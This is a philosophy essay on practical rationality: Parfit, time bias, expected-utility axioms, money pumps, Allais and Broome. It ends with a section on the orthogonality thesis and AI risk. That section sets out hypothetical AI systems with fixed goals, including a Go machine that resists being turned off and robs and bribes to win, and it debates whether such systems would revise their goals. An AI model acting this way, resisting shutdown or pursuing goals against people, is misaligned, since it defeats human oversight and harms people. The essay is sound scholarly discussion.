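| Version | What a person has most reason to do | What it implies about Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Whatever would best fulfil her present desires | She should refuse the injection. |
| Deliberative | Whatever would best achieve what she would now want if she knew the facts and thought clearly, free from distorting influences | She should refuse it if her indifference would survive this process. |
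| Critical | Whatever would best fulfil those of her present desires that aren't irrational, along with any that reason requires her to have | She should have it if reason requires enough concern for one's own future. |

Parfit counted intentions and projects as desires here. The instrumental version is a theory of reasons, so it belongs with the desire-based theories and isn't instrumentalism in the strict sense.

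No version implies that people should care only about their present experiences. Suppose you are in pain that will end for good in a minute. If you press a button, it will stop at once but soon come back and last for fifty years. Someone who cared only about her present experiences would press the button. But most people now want very much to avoid fifty years of pain, so even the instrumental version implies that they should wait.

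Parfit preferred the critical version. It can include a requirement to care equally about all parts of one's life, without making this concern more important than every other. So we can think Nora is irrational without accepting the self-interest theory, which implies that the man who dies for others is irrational too.

### "I" and "now"

Parfit's *appeal to full relativity* starts from the fact that the self-interest theory treats people and times differently.

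| Theory | Is it neutral between people? | Is it neutral between times? |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial morality | Yes | Yes |
| Self-interest theory | No | Yes |
| Present-aim theory | No | No |

Suppose an egoist tells Nora that next year's pain will hurt no less for being in the future. This seems an excellent reason for her to care about it. But a moralist can tell the egoist that a stranger's pain hurts no less for being a stranger's. If the egoist replies that he is asking what *he* has reason to do, Nora can reply that she is asking what she has reason to do *now*. The egoist has to answer both of them, and it is hard to answer Nora without also helping the moralist.

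The self-interest theory also has trouble with changes in values. Nagel described a young man who loves risk and spontaneity but expects to value security, wealth and status in twenty years. If his interests consist in fulfilling his desires throughout his life, the self-interest theory requires him to give those future values the same weight as his present ones, even if he now thinks they are worthless. Parfit found this indefensible, because a person who thinks some values are better justified than others has to act on the ones he now believes are justified.

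Past desires cause a similar problem. Parfit imagines that for many years he wanted above all to be a poet. He no longer wants to, though he thinks poetry is as worthwhile as ever. If it makes no difference when a person has a desire, he has a strong reason to write poems now, which is hard to believe. But if he can ignore the old desire because he no longer has it, the egoist must explain why he can't ignore future desires because he doesn't have them yet. An egoist can avoid this by saying that a person's good consists in happiness and freedom from pain instead of the fulfilment of desires, since nobody can make the past happier or less painful. But this makes egoism even more obviously a view about what is worth having.

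### What an egoist can say

Parfit thought there was some force in the reply that next year will at some point be "now" for Nora, while a stranger will never be "me" for her. Sidgwick also believed that the distinction between one person and another is real and fundamental, so he didn't press his own question against prudence.

David Brink has developed this defence by appealing to compensation. If Nora accepts one unit of pain to spare herself ten, she also gets the benefit. If she accepts it to spare a stranger ten, she gets nothing back unless the stranger returns the favour. This explains why someone might reasonably be neutral between times but not between people.

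Nora may object that she gets nothing back *today*. Brink can answer that momentary stages of a person don't deliberate or act. Deciding about an injection and having one both take time, so the agent must be a person who exists over time. Parfit himself doubted that a "me-now" could have interests of its own.

This seems a good answer to the claim that Nora's future self is just like a stranger. It doesn't show that her own good should be her supreme aim, so the man who dies for others may still be rational. An instrumentalist also can't use it against Nora, because it gives her grounds for caring about next year, and instrumentalists hold that reason requires no such concern.

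### Future Tuesdays

Parfit also tried to show that some patterns of concern are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares in the normal way about all his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be his, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds his pain as much as anyone would.

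The man makes no factual mistake, so Hume's followers seem unable to criticise him. Parfit thought the man was irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. He said the same of another man, who cares only half as much about anything more than a year away and so prefers three weeks of pain in thirteen months to two weeks of pain in eleven. Parfit also thought it irrational to care greatly about strangers within a mile of one's home and hardly at all about those just beyond it.

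Sharon Street defended the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She asked what he would be like if we described him fully. On one interpretation, his preferences change at midnight, and he bitterly regrets having arranged the operation. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical blog post, reports Street's point that his earlier and later selves would then be at war. On Monday he might have to hide the telephone so that he couldn't use it on Tuesday to cancel the operation.

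Suppose instead that his attitude stays the same all week. On Tuesday he has sensations that would be agony for us, but he doesn't mind them or wish he had chosen otherwise. Street thinks that such a person, if he were truly coherent, would be very strange but wouldn't be making a mistake. We find him irrational because we keep imagining someone more like ourselves.

This is convincing about the second man, but he isn't the one Parfit described. If he doesn't mind what he feels on Tuesdays, it is doubtful that he is in agony, and if he isn't, he isn't choosing agony over a milder pain. Parfit's man does mind the pain on Tuesday, so whether he is making a mistake depends on whether his dislike of it then gives him a reason on Monday to avoid it. The same question arises about Nora and about Parfit's earlier example of someone indifferent to future agony. The Tuesday case makes the indifference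 look more arbitrary, but an instrumentalist who denies that there are any reasons for final concerns can say that everyone's final concerns are arbitrary in this sense.

### Preferring pain to be over

Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, distinguishes two common attitudes to time. People discount the future, preferring pleasures sooner and pains later, and discount the past, caring less about experiences that are over.

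Discounting the future can make people reverse their decisions. Suppose a man can have a reward worth 10 in May or one worth 15 in June, and he divides each reward's value by one plus the number of months he has to wait. In March, the May reward is worth about 3.3 to him and the June reward about 3.8, so he plans to wait for June. When May comes, the May reward is worth 10 and the June reward 7.5, so he takes the smaller one. If he instead halved a reward's value for each month of waiting, he would prefer the May reward in both March and May. Discounting at a constant rate therefore prevents the reversal, but doesn't make him more patient.

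In Parfit's best-known example of past discounting, you wake up in a hospital and can't remember whether you have had your operation, because patients take a drug afterwards that makes them forget it. The nurse says that either you had ten hours of very painful surgery yesterday, or you will have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope for the first, although it means more pain in their lives overall.

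If timing never matters in itself, this preference is as irrational as Nora's. But Parfit noticed that people feel differently about those they love. He imagined being an exile who hears that his dying mother faces months of suffering, then learns the next day that she has already suffered and died. He thought he would be nearly as distressed as before. This makes it hard to claim that past suffering doesn't matter.

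Many philosophers accept a bias towards the future but condemn a bias towards the near. Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan reject both in *Against Time Bias* (2015). Tom Dougherty argued in 2011 that someone who ignores past pain and prefers to reduce risk can end up with more pain for certain. In his example, a patient receives one of two treatments, chosen by a coin toss she doesn't see. The early treatment involves four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, while the late one involves three hours on Thursday. She won't remember Tuesday.

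1. On Monday, she faces either five hours of pain or three. A doctor offers her a pill that will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she gets the early treatment and lengthen it by 30 if she gets the late one. She takes it, because it brings the two outcomes closer together at the cost of half a minute's extra pain on average.
2. On Wednesday, she cares only about what is still to come, which is either 31 minutes or three and a half hours. The doctor offers a second pill that will shorten the pain by 29 minutes if she is having the late treatment and lengthen it by 30 if she is having the early one. She takes this too, for the same reason.
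3. Whichever treatment she gets, the two pills together give her one extra minute of pain.

If she had cared equally about past pain, she would have refused the second pill, because it increases the difference between the two totals. Knowing on Monday that she will take the second pill doesn't help her either, because taking the first one still reduces her risk.

Someone who thinks past discounting is rational could blame the patient's attitude to risk, but that attitude seems reasonable. A better reply is that each choice makes sense given what she cares about when she makes it. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma can also do worse than they could have, and egoists don't conclude that either is irrational.

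### Rationality at a moment

Brian Hedden takes this comparison seriously in *Reasons without Persons* (2015), where he defends *time-slice rationality*. On this view, what rationality requires of a person at a given time doesn't depend directly on her attitudes at other times, and her relation to her past and future selves has no special importance for rationality. Hedden thinks sequences of choices like the patient's can be unfortunate without showing that anyone was irrational, just as a group can do badly even when each member acts rationally.

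Hedden supports the view partly with puzzles about personal identity. Suppose surgeons will divide your brain tonight and put each half into a new body. One of the two people who wake up will want a quiet life and the other an adventurous one. If rationality required you to defer to your own future preferences, you would have to know which of them, if either, will be you. He finds it implausible that what you should rationally prefer depends on that fact.

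Hedden also rejects the claim that a rational person's basic preferences must stay the same over time. On this view, if the thesis writer chose a new subject every morning and started again with a fully coherent plan, she might be rational every day, even though she would never finish anything. Hedden can respond to this problem by saying that her life goes badly, or that a person who cared about finishing a thesis would have reason to guard against such changes.

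Time-slice rationality doesn't by itself excuse Nora. A defender of Hedden's view could accept a requirement to care now about how the future will go, because it applies to Nora's present attitudes. But the defender would have to reject a requirement for Nora to give her own future special weight just because it is hers. If the defender told Nora that her pain next year is worth preventing, they would have to say the same about a stranger's.

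## Are economics and decision theory neutral about ends?

Hedden tests a person's attitudes only against the other attitudes she has at the same time. Similarly, economists and decision theorists usually ask whether a person's preferences are consistent, and leave it to her what to prefer. *What's Special about Humeanism* observes that some form of Humeanism seems to underlie most theories of rationality in the social sciences.

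The political theorist Jon Elster called this the *thin* theory of rationality in *Sour Grapes* (1983). On the thin theory, a person is rational if her beliefs are consistent, her desires are consistent, and her actions fit both, whatever the desires are for. In Elster's example, a man has a compulsive desire to kill someone and believes he can do it by sticking a pin through a doll. If he sticks the pin in, he is rational in the thin sense. Elster thought we also need a *broad* theory, which assesses the beliefs and desires themselves.

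A thinly rational person need not be selfish, though textbook examples about money can give that impression. *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a collection of essays for Gauthier, points out that someone may care about other people's interests or about setting up fair institutions. The theory applies to her in the same way.

### From choices to numbers

Many nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed dropping the concept of utility and starting from what people buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. She is inconsistent if she later buys the other basket when she could still have afforded the first. This approach, known as *revealed preference*, requires no claims about what goes on in her mind.

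Her choices between baskets show the order in which she ranks them, but not how much she prefers one to another. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern drew more information from preferences by including gambles. They proved that numbers can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms. A common modern version has four axioms. Below, X ≻ Y means that she prefers X to Y, X ~ Y means that she is indifferent between them, and X ≽ Y means that she either prefers X or is indifferent. The gamble *p*X + (1 − *p*)Y gives her X with probability *p* and Y otherwise.

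| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can rank any two options, if only as equal. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Continuity | If Y falls between X and Z, she is indifferent between Y and some gamble on X and Z. | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then Y ~ *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z for some *p* between 0 and 1 |
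| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change how she ranks them. | X ≽ Y if and only if *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≽ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for any *p* above 0 |

According to the theorem, anyone who satisfies all four has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

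### Ann and Ben

Suppose the local hospital may expand (A), stay as it is (B) or close (C). Ann prefers A to B and B to C. She is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C. If we give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, the gamble's expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Since Ann is indifferent between the gamble and B, B must also have a utility of 0.6.

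Ben has the reverse ranking because he enjoys the thought of sick people with nowhere to go. He is also indifferent between B and the same gamble. For him, C has a utility of 1 and A a utility of 0, so the gamble and B both have a utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

We can now work out what each would choose in other cases. If the alternative to B is an even chance of expansion or closure, Ann will keep the hospital as it is, because 0.5 is less than 0.6. Ben will gamble, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. If the chance of expansion rises to 70 per cent, both will gamble.

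Ann and Ben both satisfy every axiom, so the theorem gives no grounds for calling either irrational. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Decision Theory*, describe the standard theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

We gave expansion a utility of 1 because Ann prefers it; she doesn't prefer it because of the number. Utility represents her preferences without explaining or justifying them, and telling her to maximise her utility doesn't give her a new aim. The same is true of the payoffs in Gauthier's bargain.

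James Dreier points out in *Rational preference* (1996) that "utility" and "preference" have no single agreed meaning. Someone who wants to predict how corporations behave might take utility to be profit, and decision theory would then be an empirical theory. Dreier asks what the words could mean if decision theory is to be a theory of practical rationality. He hopes it can be one, because he is attracted to Humeanism and thinks a Humean account of rationality must rely heavily on decision theory.

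### Are the axioms about means and ends?

An instrumentalist who adopts decision theory needs its axioms to be requirements of means-end rationality, or at least of coherence. This isn't obvious even for completeness. Suppose a student can't say whether she would rather be a lawyer or a cellist. She isn't indifferent, since a slightly higher salary for lawyers wouldn't settle the matter. She violates completeness, but she doesn't seem to be neglecting the means to any end.

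If preferences are just dispositions to choose, she satisfies completeness automatically, because she has to choose something. But according to Steele and Stefánsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists think preferences are a kind of judgment about which option is better or more desirable. On that view, she may not have made any such judgment.

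The case for transitivity is stronger. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year. There are also an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank costs her only a little pay. But she prefers assistant to full, because it pays a lot more. The dean finds this out and offers her a series of trades:

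1. She pays $20 to exchange the full professorship for the assistant one.
2. She pays $20 to exchange the assistant professorship for the associate one.
3. She pays $20 to exchange the associate professorship for the full one.

She now has the job she started with and has lost $60, and the dean can begin again.

The dean could take anything she cares about instead of money, such as free afternoons, so the argument does not assume that she cares about money. It requires only that when she prefers one thing to another, she would give up a little of something she values to get the one she prefers. The argument appeals to instrumentalists because she ends up worse off by her own standards, whatever they are.

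A better objection is that she might know about all three offers in advance. She could then work out that she would make the third trade after the second, so accepting the second would leave her with the full professorship and less money. She prefers the assistant professorship to that, so she would stop after the first trade, and the dean couldn't exploit her.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, described a money pump that works even against people who look ahead, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, offered another. In a version from Gustafsson's book, adapted here to the dean, she knows the whole plan in advance. She can pay $20 now to keep the full professorship and hear no more offers. If she refuses, the dean will offer to exchange it for the associate professorship at no charge. If she refuses that too, he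 will offer to exchange it for the assistant one. She reasons backwards:

1. At the last offer, she would take the assistant professorship, since she prefers it to the full one.
2. So if she turned down the associate professorship, she would end up as an assistant. She prefers associate to assistant, so she would accept the associate professorship.
3. So if she refuses to pay now, she will end up as an associate. She prefers being a full professor with $20 less, so she pays.

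But she could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing every offer. If she could resolve at the start to do this and stick to it, the dean would get nothing. Rabinowicz agrees that resolute people can't be exploited, but he argues that rationality doesn't require people to be resolute, because each action's rationality is assessed separately.

It's less clear what the argument shows about someone who will never meet such a dean. Her cyclic preferences cost her nothing, so she isn't choosing ineffective means. Gustafsson says the argument's target is the structure of her preferences, not any particular choice. That seems the right reply, but then transitivity is a requirement of coherence among preferences, and losing money is only a sign of violating it. An instrumentalist can accept such a requirement only if she understands instrumentalism broadly, as the view that practical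 rationality is coherence.

### Allais's choices

Gustafsson thinks there are also compelling money pumps for completeness and independence, though for continuity he finds only something close to one. Independence is probably the most disputed of the four, because of an example that the French economist Allais published in 1953. In a common version, you draw one of a hundred tickets and face two separate choices, one between 1a and 1b and the other between 2a and 2b.

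| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1b | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2a | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 2b | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose 1a, because it makes them rich for certain. They also choose 2b, because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. But *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains independence as the idea that outcomes that are the same whatever you choose shouldn't affect your choice. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whether you choose 1a or 1b, and the same whether you choose 2a or 2b. If we ignore those tickets, the choice between 1a and 1b is identical to the choice between 2a and 2b.

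No utilities can fit both preferences. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0, that of winning a million be *m*, and that of winning five million be *f*. Then 1a has the higher expected utility only if 0.11*m* is greater than 0.10*f*, and 2b has the higher expected utility only if 0.10*f* is greater than 0.11*m*.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends these preferences in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). On her theory, people differ in what they want, what they believe, and how much weight they give to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. To value a gamble, we start with the utility of its worst outcome. We then add each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose that winning nothing, one million and five million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and that a cautious person's weight is the square of the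 probability.

- 1a is worth 1.
- 1b is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.
- 2a is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- 2b is worth 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.02.

So she chooses 1a over 1b and 2b over 2a, as many people do. Buchak thinks that means-end rationality permits this. Of two people who want the same things and agree about the probabilities, one may care more about securing a decent minimum while the other tries for the best result. If Buchak is right, expected utility theory isn't as neutral as it looks, because it rules out a way of pursuing one's ends that an instrumentalist has no obvious reason to criticise.

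Her opponents can cite the money pump argument for independence. But such arguments assume that a person's choice should depend only on what can still happen. Someone who cares about the risks of a plan as a whole may reject that assumption.

Other defenders of Allais's choices keep the axiom and redescribe the outcomes. If you choose 1b and draw ticket 1, you get nothing *after turning down a certain million*, and you may reasonably mind this more than simply getting nothing. If you do, the table leaves out something you care about, and your choices don't violate independence.

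### Maurice's holidays

Redescribing outcomes is often sensible. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses an example from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. A dinner guest would take a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. But if her host offers her the two apples and will eat the one she leaves, she politely takes the small one. Her choices form a cycle only if we leave politeness out of our description of the outcomes.

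In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome turns this into a challenge for Humeans. An *extreme* Humean believes that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational. A *moderate* Humean thinks that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Most Humeans who like decision theory are moderates.

Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers going to Rome to going mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to going to Rome. This looks like a cycle. But Maurice says that staying at home is one thing when the alternative is Rome and another when the alternative is mountaineering, because then he would look like a coward. He therefore has four options and ranks them in a consistent order:

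1. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome
2. Going to Rome
3. Going mountaineering
4. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering

But anyone can do this by describing each option as "this one when the alternative was that one", so that no outcome appears in more than one choice. Maurice's three choices would then involve six different outcomes. Transitivity applies only when two preferences have an outcome in common, so it would not rule out any pattern of choices.

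To prevent this, we could treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let Maurice distinguish as many outcomes as he likes, but require him to be indifferent between some of them. Either way, rationality would limit his individual preferences, and a Humean denies that it does. Broome concludes, in a passage that Mamou quotes, that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

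The challenge affects money pumps too. The academic could say that she doesn't want to be a full professor who paid $20 for a job she could have kept for nothing, although she wouldn't mind paying $20 otherwise. Gustafsson blocks this reply with the principle that outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks rationality requires the academic to be indifferent here. A Humean who wants to use his argument for transitivity must therefore accept a rule about what people may care about, or find another way to stop the academic from redescribing her options.

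### What a Humean can reply

Dreier answers that whether Maurice may redescribe his options depends on what he cares about. We can ask him whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because of how those two options compare. If he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it but doesn't care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home, he is irrational after all. As Mamou presents the test, Maurice has to rank staying at home when he could have gone to Rome above going mountaineering. He can never face that choice, but he can have a view about it.

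Mamou objects that the test can give the wrong result, using the example of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She cares about how Rome compares with home, so she need not prefer any way of staying at home to mountaineering. If she doesn't, she fails the test, even though her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's. Dreier could extend the test to cover every such comparison, but people would then need preferences about many choices they will never face.

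Even so, Dreier's main idea seems right. Transitivity still constrains preferences if most people don't care about most of the differences that a clever redescription could introduce. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, people chose between responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the same options were described in terms of deaths, most preferred a one-in-three chance that nobody would die to the certain death of 400. Someone with both preferences could escape the charge of inconsistency by insisting that "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" are different outcomes. But many such people would probably admit that they care only about how many people live, and a Humean can then criticise them by their own standards.

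This reply is a problem for anyone who relies on revealed preference. Maurice's behaviour alone can't show whether he is irrational, because it doesn't reveal whether he cares about looking like a coward. So Broome still seems right that rationality doesn't constrain *practical* preferences, the ones between options people could actually choose between, if we consider those preferences in isolation. An instrumentalist can probably accept this, because means-end coherence depends on what people intend and believe as well as on what they do.

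Mamou offers the Humean a different reply, arguing that decision theorists always assume their description of a problem includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can't claim that both the three-option description and the four-option one are complete. His preferences are irrational if the first is complete, but not if the second is. Mamou thinks the choice between them belongs to a separate theory of how to represent decisions, and that Broome is therefore wrong to expect decision theory or moderate Humeanism to settle it. The choice still has to be made, though, and Mamou accepts that an argument against Humeanism might succeed at that earlier stage.

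### More than one ranking

Sen had already made a broader criticism in *Rational Fools* (1977). Economists often give each person a single ranking of options and take it to show what she will choose, what is in her interests and what she thinks ought to happen. Sen thought that a person whose choices, interests and values never diverged would be something of a fool.

Sen distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, you act from sympathy when you try to stop it, and you feel better if you succeed. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment. You may then knowingly choose what is worse for you. A guest who takes the small apple when she would have enjoyed the big one more may be doing this on a small scale.

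A decision theorist can answer that one ranking is enough to represent the polite guest's choices, because it already reflects how she weighed taste against manners. This is true, but the ranking doesn't distinguish her from a guest who simply likes small apples. Sen suggested also considering how people rank their own possible rankings. A man who prefers meat to vegetables may wish that he preferred vegetables. That wish gives him grounds for criticising his own tastes, and a single ranking of meals leaves it out.

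Korsgaard has a related complaint that the word "preference" suggests a ranking without making clear whether it reflects how strongly a person desires things or which of them she ought to pursue. She thinks theorists who mean the strength of desires should say so.

The ambiguity matters most when economists give advice. In *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), Broome complains that welfare economists move almost without noticing from saying that a person prefers something to saying that she is better off with it. Broome used to brush his teeth thoroughly twice a day, and so preferred this to a quick brush. Then his dentist hinted that he was wearing his teeth out. If the dentist was right, Broome preferred what was worse for him.

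Economists can correct for mistakes like this by asking what people would prefer if they were well informed and rational, but Broome describes a case in which nobody is irrational or ill informed. A river will soon flood one side of a valley, ruining half the farmers and making the other half rich. The government could prevent this at a modest cost to everyone, and Broome asks us to suppose that doing so would be better. Nobody knows which side will flood, but each farmer thinks it will probably be the other one, so they all prefer to take the risk. Broome is inclined to think that the government should respect their unanimous wish because democracy requires it, not because their preferences make the flood better for them.

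## Does skill at reaching ends tell us which ends an agent has?

The axioms of decision theory fit Ben, who wants the hospital to close, as well as they fit Ann, who wants it to expand. Instrumentalists deny that reason requires people to have some ends rather than others. Whether an agent that is very good at finding means will in fact have those ends is a separate question. Someone who expects that Ben would want better things if he were much more intelligent conflates the two questions.

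Whether reason requires certain ends and whether intelligent agents have those ends are separate questions. If reason requires everyone to care about other people, a brilliant poisoner may still not care, and then he is irrational. If reason requires no such thing, every very intelligent being might still care about others, perhaps because only beings that grow up in company become very intelligent. An instrumentalist could accept this as a fact about how minds develop.

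The second question matters to people who study artificial intelligence (AI), because they want to know what a machine much better than people at planning would try to achieve.

### One planner, two destinations

A simple program shows how a method of finding means can be independent of the end. Suppose a van full of medicine is standing at a depot, and the program has this list of driving times:

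| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Depot to bridge | 4 |
| Depot to market | 7 |
| Bridge to market | 2 |
| Bridge to hospital | 9 |
| Market to hospital | 3 |
| Market to quarry | 8 |
| Hospital to quarry | 4 |

The program works outwards from the depot, finding the quickest route to the nearest place, then to the next nearest, and so on:

1. The bridge is 4 minutes away.
2. The market is 6 minutes away over the bridge, which beats the direct road.
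3. The hospital is 9 minutes away through the market. Going there straight from the bridge would take 13.
4. The quarry is 13 minutes away by way of the hospital. Going there straight from the market would take 14.

If we enter the hospital as the destination, the program stops after three steps and sends the van there. If we enter the quarry, because we want to dump the medicine there, the program runs one more step and sends the van past the hospital. It finds the fastest route both times, and we changed only the destination.

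The program doesn't intend anything, so it is neither means-end coherent nor incoherent. Its method of finding means works equally well for any destination, but this doesn't show that every intelligent being has a goal that is separate from its method of search.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much more general claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. A machine could have this skill to a superhuman degree and use it only to make paperclips, or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

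Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

He notes that the Humean theory of motivation would support the thesis, because on that theory no amount of knowledge guarantees any particular motive. But the thesis doesn't depend on the theory. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might be very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

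Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with almost any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for any agent to work with. He argues that rejecting even this version requires strong claims. If no highly intelligent agent could aim at making paperclips, for example, then a human society determined to build such an agent would fail, even with a million years and huge resources, and a rich society that badly wanted paperclips for itself could not pursue them effectively.

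The thesis is hard to resist as a claim about possible agents, but it is less clear which agents people could build. Armstrong says it would be trivially true of machines with a separate goal that we could swap for another, like the route planner's. But neural networks and human beings don't work like that. For these he relies partly on the variety of human ends, which have included those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. If people could build a machine as intelligent as a human being, they could presumably build one with any goal that some human being has had. Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, not to have proved it.

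### Skilled but irrational

The claim about possible agents could be true even if instrumentalism is false. Parfit held that it is irrational not to care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom answers that even if Parfit was right, a man with this indifference could still be excellent at planning, which is all that intelligence in Bostrom's sense requires.

If Kant was right, a machine that turned people into paperclips would violate the moral law, however efficiently it did so. Korsgaard thinks the instrumental principle can't guide anyone without principles about ends, so she might deny that the machine wills anything at all, but the machine would still turn people into paperclips.

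The orthogonality thesis doesn't support instrumentalism either. A clever person could believe in astrology, but that doesn't make the belief reasonable. Similarly, a skilled agent could have vile ends, and reason might still forbid them.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, question what the thesis can prove. They reconstruct a common argument that AI threatens human survival:

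1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first premise is about *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. A generally intelligent being can also reflect on what it is doing. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon argue that a generally intelligent machine could likewise reflect on its goals and revise them.

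Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. People who worry about such a machine suppose it could work out that being turned off would stop it from winning, and that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider this thought without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If the machine takes "better" to mean "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that something is better than winning is also false.

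Häggström thinks such a machine would rarely change its final goal after reflecting on it. To decide whether another goal would be better than making paperclips, the machine needs a standard, and if its only goal is to make paperclips, that standard is the number of paperclips. Keeping its goal would normally lead to more of them. Changing its goal would lead to more, however, if a more powerful machine offered a mountain of paperclips in return for adopting the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatened to destroy every paperclip it found if the paperclip maker refused.

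This describes a possible agent that reflects on its goal and keeps it. But Häggström assumes that the agent has a single final goal by which it judges everything else. Martin, who gave up his wish to live by the sea and took over his wife's choir, had no such goal. Häggström suggests that people are flexible about their goals because they are confused about what they are. That seems unfair to Martin, who at first had no definite goal to be confused about.

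So Müller and Cannon are right that general intelligence can change an agent's ends. But to dismiss the argument about AI, they need to show that intelligence would change those ends for the better. Their example doesn't show this, because the adult who lets the child win already cares whether the child is happy.

### Would understanding change its ends?

Moral realists believe that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. Some of them expect greater intelligence to improve an agent's ends, for roughly this reason:

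1. There are truths about which ends are worth having.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. An agent that discovers that its end is worthless will give it up.
4. So no sufficiently intelligent agent will have a worthless end.

A realist can accept the first two claims and reject the third, which is about what moves agents. A machine might act against its own judgment, like the man who plans an affair against his. Häggström considers defining "negative utility" without reference to the machine's goal, for example as more violations of the Ten Commandments. The Go machine could presumably agree that killing everyone would violate them and still keep playing.

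A realist may answer that anyone who *fully* understands a moral truth is moved by it, just as McDowell thought anyone who fully understood the shy man's distress would be. But if full understanding includes being moved, skill at planning may not be enough to achieve it. Bostrom likewise says that an agent could have perfect instrumental rationality but lack some faculty it needs to comprehend moral facts fully.

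Realists can also compare morality with mathematics. A machine would have to know a lot of mathematics to carry out ambitious plans, and if it can discover truths about numbers, perhaps it can discover truths about value too. But mistakes in arithmetic tend to spoil plans. If an engineer gets her sums wrong, her bridge may fall down, whereas a paperclip factory runs just as well even if paperclips aren't worth making. Practice at achieving goals would therefore help correct mistakes about arithmetic, but not necessarily mistakes about value. Reflection might not correct those either, since a perfectly consistent outlook can still be morally wrong.

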